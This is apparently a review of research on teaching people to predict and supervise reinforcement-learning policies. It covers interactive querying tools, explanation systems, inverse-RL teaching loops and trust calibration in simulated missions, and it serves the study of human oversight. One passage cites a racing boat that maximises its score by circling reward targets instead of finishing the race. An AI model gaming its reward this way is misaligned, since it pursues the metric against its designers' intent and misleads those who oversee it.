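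This method can miss failures. The clip in the example matches only because the car reached lane 4, so the query would not have found it if the car had crashed in lane 3. In a later experiment, one participant added a destination lane to a query to challenge the car and perhaps see it crash, and the experimenter had to explain that the system would show only successful attempts. To find out how often the car fails, an operator would have to leave the end of the clip blank and count the outcomes.

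The labels also limit what an operator can ask. Participants wanted to specify the car's speed, its distance from other cars and the positions of those cars. They were also curious about obstacles on the road, merging lanes, emergency vehicles and cars that brake suddenly, which are much the same situations a supervisor would worry about. Amitai and colleagues write that such requests are either complex or impossible to express in their logic.

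### Can people use it, and does it help?

The researchers first tested whether members of the public could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people online and left out two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched queries to clips and to written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions with four options each. They did better than chance on every question, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six. Most mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or from ignoring the menu for what happens during the clip. Participants found the system effective but gave it neutral ratings for efficiency.

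The questions tested whether people could read a query, and the second experiment tested whether they could think of a useful one. Its participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by the diverse version of HIGHLIGHTS, in order of importance. Each student thought aloud while working through the tasks in an interview with one of the researchers.

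The researchers built each faulty car by joining two policies. One drove the car normally until a trigger event, when the other took over. In the first task, students had to pick the trigger from a list of four. All eight ASQ-IT users eliminated the wrong options and found the right one, six of them as soon as they searched for it. The HIGHLIGHTS viewers could only wait for the options to appear and mostly chose the one they had seen most often.

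For the second task, the students watched two clips of another car and learned that its fault was trying to collide with other vehicles. They then proposed triggers for this fault. The correct trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Finally, the students tested their ideas with their system and chose one answer. An exact answer earned three points, and a partly correct answer earned one. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023), the first version of the paper, gives the example of naming only one of the two conditions. During the proposal stage, students could also earn two points by including the exact trigger among several guesses.

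| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before testing | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Students who revised their hypotheses | 6 | 1 |
| Students who named the exact trigger at the end | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

The ASQ-IT group started behind and finished ahead, but the sample is too small to show that the system caused this. Four of the eight students who used ASQ-IT gave exact answers, against one of the five who used the other system. If the choice of system made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to ASQ-IT about 32% of the time. The equivalent figure for the number of students who revised their hypotheses is about 9%, which is stronger evidence but still weak.

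The scoring also made the HIGHLIGHTS group's decline look worse. Three of its five members first scored two points for listing several guesses. The final answer had to be a single guess, so they could not score two again. One rose to three and the others dropped to one.

The interviews are more informative than the averages. One ASQ-IT user first thought the car was speeding up to catch others, which was completely wrong. After nine queries and 72 clips, this student found the exact trigger. Of the six ASQ-IT users who revised their hypotheses, four improved their scores and none did worse. By contrast, three of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers replaced the correct hypothesis with a more general one that was only partly right. They complained that they could not call up the clips they needed to test their ideas.

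The study also offers a little evidence on whether questioning a policy improves people's knowledge or only their confidence. In the researchers' judgement, six of the eight ASQ-IT users had good reasons for their change in confidence. Two became more confident after finding the trigger, and four became less confident after revising their answer or realising they hadn't found the exact trigger. Amitai and colleagues treat this finding cautiously because the sample was small and people differ widely in how confident they are.

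### Setting up a scene

In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) tested AI Teacher, a system that lets users set the state themselves. In one of its tasks, a rescue robot moves around a small grid that may contain a fire, debris, a patient, a hospital and a pond. Users can move the robot, change the scene's features and ask what the robot would do next. The system can also present short lessons chosen by an algorithm that estimates what the user already believes.

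The researchers define a user's knowledge as the fraction of states in which the user correctly predicts the robot's action:

K = states predicted correctly ÷ all states

Like the likelihood score, this measure gives little weight to rare faults. An operator who doesn't know about a fault in 2% of states can still score 0.98.

In the study, 24 participants each learned about three simulated robots. For each robot, they could see 25 examples of a state and the robot's action in it. An earlier algorithm chose all the examples for one robot, and the participants chose them all for another. For the remaining robot, participants could divide the 25 examples between their own questions and AI Teacher's lessons. The researchers varied which method went with which robot. Participants then predicted the robot's action in 20 states, half of them random and half picked by the researchers.

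People who could mix lessons with their own questions scored higher for all three robots than people who saw only examples chosen by the earlier algorithm. The gap was widest for a recycling robot (90% versus 68%). But across the whole experiment, the teaching method had no statistically significant effect on predictions (p = 0.17) or on understanding of the robot's goals (p = 0.22). It did significantly affect how people rated the learning experience (p = 0.049). So the evidence that participants preferred some methods is stronger than the evidence that they learned more from them.

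AI Teacher also used a different algorithm to produce its lessons than the one that chose all the examples in the other condition. Better lessons could therefore explain some of the difference in results, even if the chance to ask questions added nothing.

Mixing examples chosen by people with examples chosen by the system produced about the same scores as letting people choose every example. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may know the gaps in their own understanding better than the system can predict them. In these tasks, though, good questions are easy to think of from the scene. Anyone who sees a fire and a patient will wonder which the robot attends to first, whereas nothing about the leftmost lane of a highway suggests a question to ask.

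Participants found a navigation robot the hardest to understand, although it had only 400 possible states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. The researchers think this was because the navigation robot did unexpected things, such as moving backwards. People who assume that a robot always faces the way it is going have no reason to set up a scene that would prove them wrong.

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) tested a newer system, InterPReT, on a racing game. People without technical training teach a car to drive by giving it instructions and demonstrations. They can choose the car's starting position, direction and speed, then watch it drive a full run. The car learns by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning. The main findings of the 34-person study concern how robustly the cars drove and how usable the system was, not whether people could predict what their car would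 do.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, instead replace the policy with a short list of rules that imitate it. For a task in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, two rules matched the original policy's performance. They also built an interactive tool to help explain the rules. They had six language models rate how easy the rules were to interpret, but didn't test whether people understood them, leaving a survey of people for future work.

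These rules are a surrogate for the original policy, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues warn that small differences between the two can add up over time and lead to different trajectories. The rules may therefore correctly predict what the policy will do in the next second but not over the next minute.

Engineers can also use the rules to test the policy by forcing it to act differently. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues adapt a method called LEGIBLE, which takes a rule from one situation, mirrors it and makes the policy follow the mirrored rule in the opposite situation. If the policy then earns more reward, it has a weakness in that situation. On the highway, an engineer could make the car brake in the leftmost lane the way it does in the rightmost lane. A higher reward would reveal a weakness in the leftmost lane, even if no operator had thought to ask about it.

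### Why, why not and when

Users of MYCIN, a medical decision system from the 1970s, could ask how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it had used. A neural network has no such rules to display. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) therefore fit a decision tree to the policy. The tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no tests and ends in the action the policy takes. Their program, PolicyExplainer, uses the tree to answer three types of question.

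To explain why the policy took an action, PolicyExplainer lists the conditions that led to it, such as "the passenger is south of the taxi". To explain why the policy didn't take another action, the program finds the most similar state in which it would have, and shows the conditions for both actions. To explain when the policy takes an action, the program shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states.

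In one of the researchers' examples, a robot has room for two boxes but has learned to carry only one at a time. A user who sees it pass a box can ask why it moved east instead of picking the box up. The answer shows that it was already carrying one. If the user then asks when the robot picks up boxes, the answer shows that it does so only when it is empty.

These answers describe the conditions for an action but not its expected benefit. They could also mislead a supervisor about rare situations. The trees match the policies in at least 99% of states, but the errors might be concentrated in a few similar states. If the leftmost lane accounts for 2% of states and contains every error, the explanations could be wrong for up to half of that lane's states. An operator who asks when the car accelerates might also see only the three most common cases, all on open road, and miss a fault in the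 leftmost lane because it is the fourth most common.

Ten graduate students compared PolicyExplainer with a system that explained itself in text. They found PolicyExplainer's visual explanations much easier to understand, and several gave up on the text. All ten gave PolicyExplainer six or seven out of seven for increasing their trust in the agent. Three HIV researchers who tried it on a drug-treatment policy also found it easy to use. However, the students only told the experimenter when they thought they had understood an explanation, and the experimenter didn't check by asking them to predict anything. The study therefore shows that PolicyExplainer made people feel they understood the policy and raised their trust in it, but not whether they actually understood it.

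*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) answers "why not" questions with pictures and tests what people learned. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. If a user would have preferred a different action, the world model predicts the state that would have followed from it. A reverse world model then works backwards from that state to one in which the agent would have taken the preferred action. It learns this from the agent's own experience, played in reverse. The user can compare the resulting picture with the real scene to see what led the agent to choose a different action.

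In the experiment, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a fictional world. The researchers had trained the agents on one fixed layout and then moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure, and 37 of them also saw a picture of what the agent had expected for each snapshot. They then had to identify the object and what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

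People who saw the pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. The pictures helped in all four scenarios. Accuracy rose from 33% to 86% when an important object had moved, but only from 3% to 27% when the missing object was not needed for the recipe. The pictures did not slow people down, and those who saw them reported less mental effort.

This is the clearest evidence so far that showing people an alternative state can improve their understanding. But the researchers selected the moments to illustrate, so participants didn't ask any questions. The task was also unusually well suited to the method. Each agent had memorized a single layout, so a picture of a state in which it would take the preferred action looked much like that layout, and participants could look for how the actual state differed. A more adaptable agent might take the preferred action in many different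 states, so one picture would explain less.

People who saw the pictures also reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034), even though every agent they watched had failed. They may have been rating the explanations rather than the agents, since one questionnaire statement was "I am wary of the tool." Still, a trainer would not want operators to become more willing to rely on a policy because its failure was explained clearly.

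The world model can also be wrong. Singh and colleagues note that it must make good predictions even in parts of the environment that the agent rarely visited in training, and that world models tend to lose information about how the environment works where it has little effect on the policy. A car that spent almost no time in the leftmost lane could therefore have a poor model of it, and an operator couldn't tell from the picture. Longer predictions are more likely to contain errors. If each step has a 2% chance of error, a 30-step prediction will contain at least one mistake about 45% of the time. If the original simulator is available, an engineer can check the picture by recreating the scene there and running the policy from it.

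### The price of free exploration

The strongest reason to let operators ask their own questions is that no one else knows exactly what they misunderstand. The ASQ-IT users who rejected a wrong idea did so because they could go straight to the clips that contradicted it. In the AI Teacher study, 92% of participants rated being able to choose their own examples as important to their learning.

Questioning the policy takes effort, however. The ASQ-IT users made about six queries and watched 30 clips, on average, to investigate one fault they already knew existed. Running all 30,000 possible queries at one minute each would take 500 hours. Amitai and colleagues chose graduate students partly because people on paid survey sites want to finish quickly and have little reason to explore. Professional operators have more reason to be thorough, but many will also be short of time.

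Operators may also ask the wrong questions. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users guessed triggers unlike any they had seen in the training task, such as the car's speed or its regret about an earlier move. The HIGHLIGHTS viewers guessed only kinds of trigger they had already seen, and four of the five included the right one among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. The groups were too small to show whether the systems caused the difference. More fundamentally, Qian and Unhelkar point out that learning by asking questions assumes people know what they don't know.

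People can also search only for evidence that supports what they already think. Amitai and colleagues report one case of this confirmation bias, in which an ASQ-IT user found only part of the answer but became more confident in it. This was probably the student who made three queries, rejected no hypotheses and finished with one point. It happened even though the researchers had asked all the students beforehand how they would confirm or refute their ideas.

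The system made it easy to mistake an incomplete theory for a correct one. Suppose a student thinks the car goes wrong whenever it is above another car, but it actually does so only when it is also in lane 2. One participant who searched for clips of the car above another car got mostly clips from lane 2, so most results would seem to confirm the student's theory. The student could disprove it by searching for the same position outside lane 2, but the menus had no "not in" option. Users asked for one because without it they have to check the other lanes one at a time.

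Some guidance could reduce these drawbacks while leaving operators free to explore. Amitai and colleagues suggest that users start with HIGHLIGHTS clips for a general impression, then use queries to investigate particular behaviour. A list of possible faults might also help, since all eight ASQ-IT users found the right answer in the study's first task, where they had four options to check. People who know where driving policies tend to fail would need to write the list, and it would not help with a fault that nobody had thought of.

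Operators also need to learn how to test an idea properly. Someone who suspects that the car can't cope with lorries might find several crashes behind lorries in the leftmost lane and stop there. Searching for clips of lorries in the other lanes would show the car braking normally, and searching for clips of smaller vehicles in the leftmost lane would show it driving into them too, suggesting that the problem is the lane rather than the lorries.

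## Teaching by prediction and correction

Operators who ask their own questions can test only the ideas they already have. A teaching program can instead choose the scene, ask the operator what the policy will do, and then run the policy to show the answer. The programs in this section teach people a policy's objectives and how it trades them off, so that they can predict its behaviour themselves.

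### Inferring priorities from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a policy's behaviour. People seem to understand one another in a similar way. Someone who sees a neighbour skip the nearest shop for a cheaper one may infer that the neighbour cares more about price than distance, and can then guess where the neighbour will buy petrol.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to a robot that delivers packages on a small grid. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for each patch of mud it crosses, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. The learner knows the map, the possible moves and which features affect the score, but not how many points each is worth.

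In a simplified version of their example, the robot's penalty for driving through mud equals three steps, and the learner tries to estimate it from the robot's routes. In one scene, a patch of mud lies on the shortest route, and going round it takes two extra steps. The robot goes round, so the learner can conclude that the penalty is at least two steps, because otherwise the robot would have driven through. In another scene, going round would take four extra steps, and the robot drives through the mud, so the penalty is at most four steps.

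### How a demonstration rules out rewards

The total reward of a path is a weighted sum of what happens along it. Let w_m, w_r and w_s be the weights for crossing mud, recharging and taking a step, and let μ list how often each of these happens on a path. Leaving out discounting, a robot that behaves optimally takes the path shown instead of an alternative only if

w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

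The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The two-step detour crosses one fewer mud patch than the direct path and takes two more steps, so the difference in counts is (−1, 0, 2). This gives

−w_m + 2w_s ≥ 0, or w_m ≤ 2w_s

If a step is worth −1, mud must be worth −2 or less. When the robot does not take the four-step detour, the difference is (1, 0, −4), so w_m ≥ 4w_s and mud must be worth −4 or more. The recharging entry is zero both times, so the learner still knows nothing about the value of recharging.

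Each inequality divides the space of possible weights into two half-spaces separated by a flat boundary. The weights in one half-space are compatible with the robot's choice, and the learner can discard those in the other. The demonstration's behaviour equivalence class is the set of reward functions under which the path shown is still optimal.

Doubling all the weights would not change what the robot does, so Lee and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1. Each candidate set of weights is then a point on a sphere. The smaller the area of the sphere that is consistent with a demonstration, the more a learner who reasons perfectly can learn from it.

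A learner who knows that a patch of mud costs between two and four steps can predict the robot's route in any scene with one patch in the way and no chance to recharge. Two routes between the same squares on a grid always differ by an even number of steps, so no detour adds exactly three. The range is not enough when the direct route crosses three patches and the detour adds eight steps. The mud then costs 9, so the robot takes the detour. A learner who estimates 2.5 steps per patch has understood both demonstrations correctly, but expects the robot to drive through at a cost of 7.5.

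An engineer could avoid this problem by telling people the weights. Lee and colleagues doubt that most people could work out the best behaviour from a list of numbers, particularly if it included many features or vague ones such as a car's aggressiveness. Even the delivery robot's weights take some care to apply. The robot will cross a mud patch to recharge if this adds no steps, since it gains 3.5 and loses 3, but not if it adds two. The researchers also cite a study suggesting that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) considers both ways of conveying a reward.

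### Choosing demonstrations that surprise the learner

How much people learn from a demonstration depends on what they expected to see. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm compares the robot's path with alternatives that differ by a single action and then follow the robot's best route again. Lee and colleagues think people are unlikely to check a path so methodically. Some of these alternatives are also routes that no reward in the delivery task would produce, such as one that avoids the mud at first and drives through it later.

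Their program instead samples sets of weights that the learner might have in mind and computes the path that each would lead to. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the most remaining weights when the learner compares it with those paths. Someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud may expect it to do so however long the detour. Watching the robot cross the mud rather than take a four-step detour would correct that belief.

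The same model of the learner can estimate how hard a test will be. A test is hard if few of the weights the learner might believe in would produce the right answer. In an online study of 216 people, participants predicted the robot's exact path in 86% of the tests rated easy, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were also less confident on harder tests, so their confidence gave some indication of where they were likely to be wrong.

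The study compared demonstrations chosen in this way with ones chosen by the standard method. Each participant learned about three grid tasks, one of which included a skateboard that reduced the penalty for every step. The researchers replaced mud and other objects with abstract shapes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about them. Participants watched five or seven demonstrations per task and then traced the robot's path in six new scenes.

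On hard tests, the demonstrations based on the learner's expectations raised the share of correct paths from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048). On easy tests, they lowered it from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). They made no significant difference overall. Participants also said understanding the robot took more mental effort.

The drop in scores on easy tests came from people who learned about all the features at once, who got 75% right. Those whose demonstrations introduced the features gradually got 91% and seem to have avoided the drop, though they reported the most mental effort of any group. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

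Gradual teaching has not always helped. Lee's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, includes an earlier experiment in which people did better on hard tests when the demonstrations did not build up in difficulty. Scores on hard tests did improve when the scenes were visually simple and similar, so that the important change stood out. Participants also rated the demonstrations with the most information, measured by the area on the sphere, as less informative than those with little. A trainer who kept only the clips that operators found informative might discard those that could teach them the most.

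### Tracking what the learner believes

The 2022 program planned every demonstration in advance and assumed that the learner would understand each one. Once it had ruled out a set of weights, it couldn't account for a learner who missed the point or forgot it. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) instead uses a particle filter to track the learner's beliefs, which can't be observed directly.

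Each particle is one possible belief about the reward weights, together with a number for how plausible it is that the learner holds that belief. After every demonstration, the program updates the plausibility of each particle. A particle in the permitted half-space keeps its value. The program multiplies the value of any other particle by

e^(κ n·x)

and then rescales the values so that they add up to 1. Here x is the particle's position on the sphere, n is the direction pointing into the permitted half-space, and κ controls how harshly the program treats disagreement. On the wrong side of the boundary n·x is negative, so the multiplier shrinks as the particle gets further from the boundary. It never reaches zero, which means that a belief can recover if the learner later acts on it.

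The following invented example involves three beliefs about the penalty for mud and uses a fixed multiplier of 0.2 for any belief that disagrees with the evidence.

| What the learner does | Mud costs 1 step | Mud costs 3 steps | Mud costs 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sees the robot take a two-step detour | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sees the robot refuse a four-step detour | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
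| Predicts a four-step detour in a test | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

After the two demonstrations, the program's best estimate is that the learner has understood. The wrong answer in the test is evidence that the learner still thinks crossing mud is worse than taking four steps, so the program returns to the estimate it had before it showed the robot not taking the long detour. It should then teach that point again, whereas a program that had planned its lessons in advance would have moved on to recharging.

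When a few particles account for nearly all the plausibility, the program draws a new set concentrated on the likely beliefs. The program resets the filter if an answer contradicts almost every particle in the current set. To decide what to show next, it picks particles that lie far apart and works out the path a learner with each of those beliefs would expect.

Other programs model the learner differently. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein do so in a paper for *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) edited. They point out that some earlier methods choose among a fixed list of rewards or policies, which must include the true one, and become slower as the list grows. They also assume that people expect an agent to choose well most of the time, but not always:

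P(a | s) = e^(αQ(s, a)) ÷ Σ e^(αQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and a larger α means the agent picks the better action more reliably. With α = 1, an agent choosing between two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if their Q-values differ by 1, and 99% of the time if they differ by 5. A learner who thinks this way would treat a choice between actions with close Q-values, such as a two-step detour around mud that carries a penalty of three, as fairly weak evidence.

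### The teaching loop

Lee and colleagues built the 2024 program around two ideas from education. One is to keep each example slightly beyond what the learner understands, in what educators call the zone of proximal development. The other is the testing effect, the finding that people learn more when they spend part of their study time on tests.

The program breaks down knowledge of the reward into individual inequalities and groups related ones into lessons. For the delivery robot, the lessons cover the trade-off between mud and steps, then between recharging and steps, and then among all three. Each lesson begins with demonstrations that add one inequality at a time, such as a lower limit on the penalty for mud followed by an upper limit.

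The learner then takes a test on the lesson by tracing the robot's path in a new scene. The program makes this scene look different from the demonstrations and adds clutter, so the learner can't just copy a path. A learner who answers correctly moves on to the next lesson.

A learner who answers incorrectly immediately sees the correct path beside their own. The program compares the two paths to find the inequality the learner missed, which may not be one the lesson was meant to teach. It then shows a remedial demonstration in a visually simple scene and gives another test in a cluttered scene. If the learner fails again, the program stops showing demonstrations and alternates tests with corrections until the learner passes a test. Every demonstration and answer also updates the particle filter.

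A human instructor could run much of this loop on the highway simulator. The instructor could first show the car behind a lorry in the rightmost lane, then pause a scene in the leftmost lane, ask the operator what the car will do next, and resume the simulation. An operator who predicted braking would see the car collide, then watch a simpler example and try again with different traffic.

### What the loop improved

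To test the program, Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed the results of 204, divided equally into three groups. One group saw only demonstrations, chosen in advance by the 2022 method. The second group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer after a mistake. The third group went through the full loop. Everyone learned both the delivery task and the harder skateboard task, in which the value of fetching the skateboard depends on how far away it is and how far the robot then has to travel.

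Participants finished each task by predicting the robot's path in six new scenes. The researchers scored these predictions by regret, the reward the robot would lose by taking the participant's path instead of the best one. Driving through mud to avoid a two-step detour has a regret of 1, because the mud reduces the reward by 3 and the detour reduces it by 2.

| | Demonstrations only | With tests and corrections | Full loop |
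|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret, both tasks | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Every group had the same median number of demonstrations and tests (11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task), so the improvement did not come from more material. The group that had tests and corrections but no remedial lessons did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

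Most of the gain came from the skateboard task, where the full loop cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33 (p = 0.014). Judging from the averages, the drop in the delivery task was much smaller, from about 0.22 to 0.15. Lee and colleagues suggest that the loop may help more when a policy is harder to learn. That would be encouraging for real systems, but two grid tasks are weak evidence for how the benefit changes with difficulty.

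The study also doesn't show which part of the loop helped. No group went through the loop without the particle filter, so tracking the learner's beliefs may have added little to ordinary tests and corrections. People in the full loop had also practised tracing paths, the same task used in the final test. Nobody had to decide when to take over from the robot, and someone who traces its route well may still be poor at that.

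The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot's strategy (p = 0.41), or in how much they thought each demonstration or test had improved their understanding. This does not prove that the groups were equally confident, but an instructor who had only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the full loop, even though it produced much better predictions than demonstrations alone.

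On a five-point scale, participants rated their understanding of the delivery robot at 3.90 and of the skateboard robot at 3.34, and their predictions were also worse for the skateboard robot. They could apparently tell that one robot was harder to understand, but they could not tell how much better they might have understood it with different teaching. An operator in training usually has no other course to compare with, so feeling ready is weak evidence that the course left nothing out.

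Tests can also frustrate people who don't get enough help afterwards. On the skateboard task, participants who got corrections but no remedial lessons rated the teaching as less usable than did those who only watched demonstrations (2.64 against 3.21, p = 0.006). Several asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. The researchers suspect that people dislike discovering a gap in their understanding and getting no help to close it. Cutting the tests to improve satisfaction scores would remove the operators' only evidence of what they had misunderstood.

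### Explaining and correcting mistakes

Teachers sometimes show students a wrong solution and ask them to find the error. Narayan tried this with the delivery and skateboard tasks in the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025). In earlier classroom research, the benefits of such exercises often appeared only some time after the lesson, so Narayan tested people immediately after teaching and again 24 to 36 hours later.

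All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and received corrections when they answered a test incorrectly. A control group of 14 predicted the robot's path in each test. Another 13 also explained their predictions in writing. The last 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. Narayan took the wrong paths from the most common mistakes in data that Lee and colleagues had collected, so the paths represented real misconceptions.

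In Narayan's study, both groups that wrote explanations got more paths exactly right, on average, on the second test than on the first, while the control group got fewer. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant (p = 0.59 for the change in correct answers and p = 0.23 for the change in regret). Narayan nonetheless writes in the abstract that the findings suggest viewing incorrect demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning improve retention.

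Only 30 people took the second test. Five of the 13 who had explained their own predictions dropped out, compared with two from each of the other groups. The eight who remained had the largest average fall in regret, but they may not have been typical of the original group. People are also unlikely to understand the robot better a day after the lesson than straight after it, and chance can easily produce such a pattern in groups of eight to twelve. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps as many as 40.

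Neither exercise significantly changed how much people felt they were learning. In pilot sessions, participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If operators do the same, they will give more favourable feedback on tests they were going to pass anyway.

The written explanations also give some evidence of how people reason about a robot. Two coders sorted 363 of them into categories and agreed moderately on those both had read (kappa 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly talked about costs and rewards, such as whether a recharging station was worth the extra distance. Four mostly restated the task, and three mostly described how confident or confused they were. Only two relied mainly on copying; one participant wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously."

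People who reasoned about costs and rewards generally predicted the robot better than the others, which Narayan takes as support for modelling learners by inverse reinforcement learning. But, as in Lage and colleagues' study, abler participants may have been more likely to reason that way, and two imitators are too few for a meaningful comparison. How people reason also depends on the task. Most people in Lage and colleagues' HIV-treatment task described some form of imitation. A grid with a few coloured shapes, each carrying a cost or a reward, encourages people to think about trade-offs, while an operator watching robot arms in a factory might only try to remember the movements.

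### When no simple reward explains the policy

Lee and colleagues state three assumptions behind the 2024 program: the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot behaves optimally, and the learner knows everything about the task except the weights. In a small grid world, a computer can find the optimal path exactly and compare it with every alternative. But a neural policy trained on a simulated highway may not behave optimally for any reward its supervisors could write down.

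This matters less when a policy is good at pursuing the wrong goal. Lee's *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations* gives the example of a racing boat that learned to maximize its game score by circling through reward targets instead of quickly finishing the race. Someone who assumed the boat was trying to win would predict its route badly, but could predict it well after inferring from its choices that it prioritized the targets over finishing.

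The car with the fault in the leftmost lane has a different problem. Suppose the car loses 2 points for lost progress when it brakes behind a lorry in another lane. It brakes, so the penalty for a collision must be at least 2. In the leftmost lane, it would lose only 1 point by braking, but it accelerates into the lorry, so the penalty must be at most 1. No single penalty fits both scenes, because the car does not trade off progress against collisions at all in the leftmost lane.

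A particle filter can still produce an answer here, but a misleading one. It might start with two equally plausible beliefs, that the car's penalty for a collision is 0.5 and that it is 3, and again multiply a belief by 0.2 whenever the car contradicts it. After one clip of braking from each of the three good lanes, the odds are 125 to 1 in favour of the higher penalty. A clip of the crash in the leftmost lane reduces them only to 25 to 1. The filter would still give a probability of 96% to the belief that the car brakes to avoid collisions, so it would predict braking in the lane where the car has just failed to brake.

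An operator who reasoned like this would become more confident with every clip from the good lanes and would dismiss the crash as a slip. Models of learners who expect occasional mistakes have the same weakness if they treat those mistakes as random. An operator could learn that the fault is caused by being in the leftmost lane, but this cause is unrelated to the car's priorities. Adding a feature such as "accelerates in the leftmost lane" to the reward would make it fit the behaviour, but only someone who already knew about the fault would think of adding it.

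Regret is also unsuitable as a score when the policy is imperfect. It measures how far the learner's answer falls short of the best behaviour, which matches the robot's behaviour only if the robot is optimal. An operator who wrongly predicted that the faulty car would brake in the leftmost lane would have zero regret, because braking is the best behaviour, but would leave the car in control as it drove into the lorry. Training for imperfect policies should therefore score predictions against what the policy does in the simulator.

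With that change, much of the teaching loop no longer depends on a reward. An instructor can still ask for a prediction, run the policy, show the operator what they got wrong and test them again in a scene that looks different. A program could choose the scenes with a model of an imitating learner, like the classifier behind Menkes and colleagues' likelihood score, by finding states where the learner's prediction would differ from the policy's action. But Lee and colleagues and Narayan tested their methods only on robots that behaved optimally, so these experiments don't show how well people would learn a fault.

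Inverse reinforcement learning could also help engineers find the exceptions. They could fit a simple reward to recordings of the policy, calculate the best behaviour under that reward, and list the states where the policy does something else. On the highway, many of the serious exceptions would be in the leftmost lane. The operator could then learn the car's priorities as a general rule and practise predicting the exceptions separately. The list would also contain harmless exceptions, such as lane changes on an empty road, so the engineers would need to rank them all by how much damage each could do.

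## Practising supervision in simulated missions

An operator who can predict the policy's next move in a paused scene still has to act on that prediction while the car is moving, when other work competes for attention and mistakes have consequences. A simulated mission adds these pressures and gives operators feedback on their take-overs as well as their beliefs about the policy.

Knowing about a fault helps less if the operator can't act on it in time. On the invented highway where the car spends equal time in all four lanes, taking over only in the leftmost lane lowers the average cost per stretch from 0.875 to 0.625. Suppose an operator knows about the fault but is busy and notices only half of the car's moves into that lane. The average cost is then 0.75, so inattention removes half the benefit of an accurate mental model.

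### Designing a mission around a fallible robot

*Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, describes an online game in which a person and a robot search the buildings of a town. The robot enters each building first, checks for dangers such as gunmen and toxic chemicals, and recommends whether the person should put on protective gear. The person decides whether to wear it and then goes in. The person never takes over the robot's controls, but deciding whether to follow or reject its advice is similar to deciding whether to leave a policy in control or take over from it.

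In some earlier simulations, people directed the robot. Here the robot works by itself, and the person does a separate search because the designers feared that people with nothing to do would only watch the robot. A time limit encourages both to keep working. The designers also chose not to colour dangerous buildings red on the map, so that people would depend on the robot's messages.

Mistakes also had to have serious consequences. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people will do what even an incompetent robot asks if the consequences are trivial. They wanted to infer trust from behaviour as well as from questionnaires. Someone who sends the robot back to search a building again, or opens its camera feed to check on it, probably doesn't trust it.

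In a 2018 version of the game, the person has ten minutes to enter 15 buildings. Putting on the gear and taking it off take 20 seconds each, and entering a dangerous building without it means losing three minutes. Using the gear at every building would take up all ten minutes, while always believing a robot that missed three dangers would lose the person nine minutes. The gear is worth wearing when the chance of danger is above 40 ÷ 180, or about 22%, so people need to know when the robot is likely to be wrong.

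The experiments used a simpler task than the original design. Participants only had to decide whether to believe the robot and press a key or button to enter or leave. They faced consequences for mistakes but had little competing work, so the results provide almost no evidence about divided attention.

### Following the right advice

In the main experiment, reported in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill recruited 160 people online and analysed results from 140. Each person worked with one of six robots on three missions of eight buildings each. Three robots were always right, while the other three had a faulty camera, sometimes missed gunmen and were wrong about one building in six. Entering a dangerous building without protective gear was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

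Every robot reported whether it had assessed a building as safe. At each level of ability, one robot added nothing, one gave its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") and one listed what its sensors had detected. Between 18 and 31 people worked with each robot.

The messages made no significant difference to people whose robot was always right. They ignored between 7% and 12% of its recommendations, all of them correct. With the faulty robots, the messages made a large difference:

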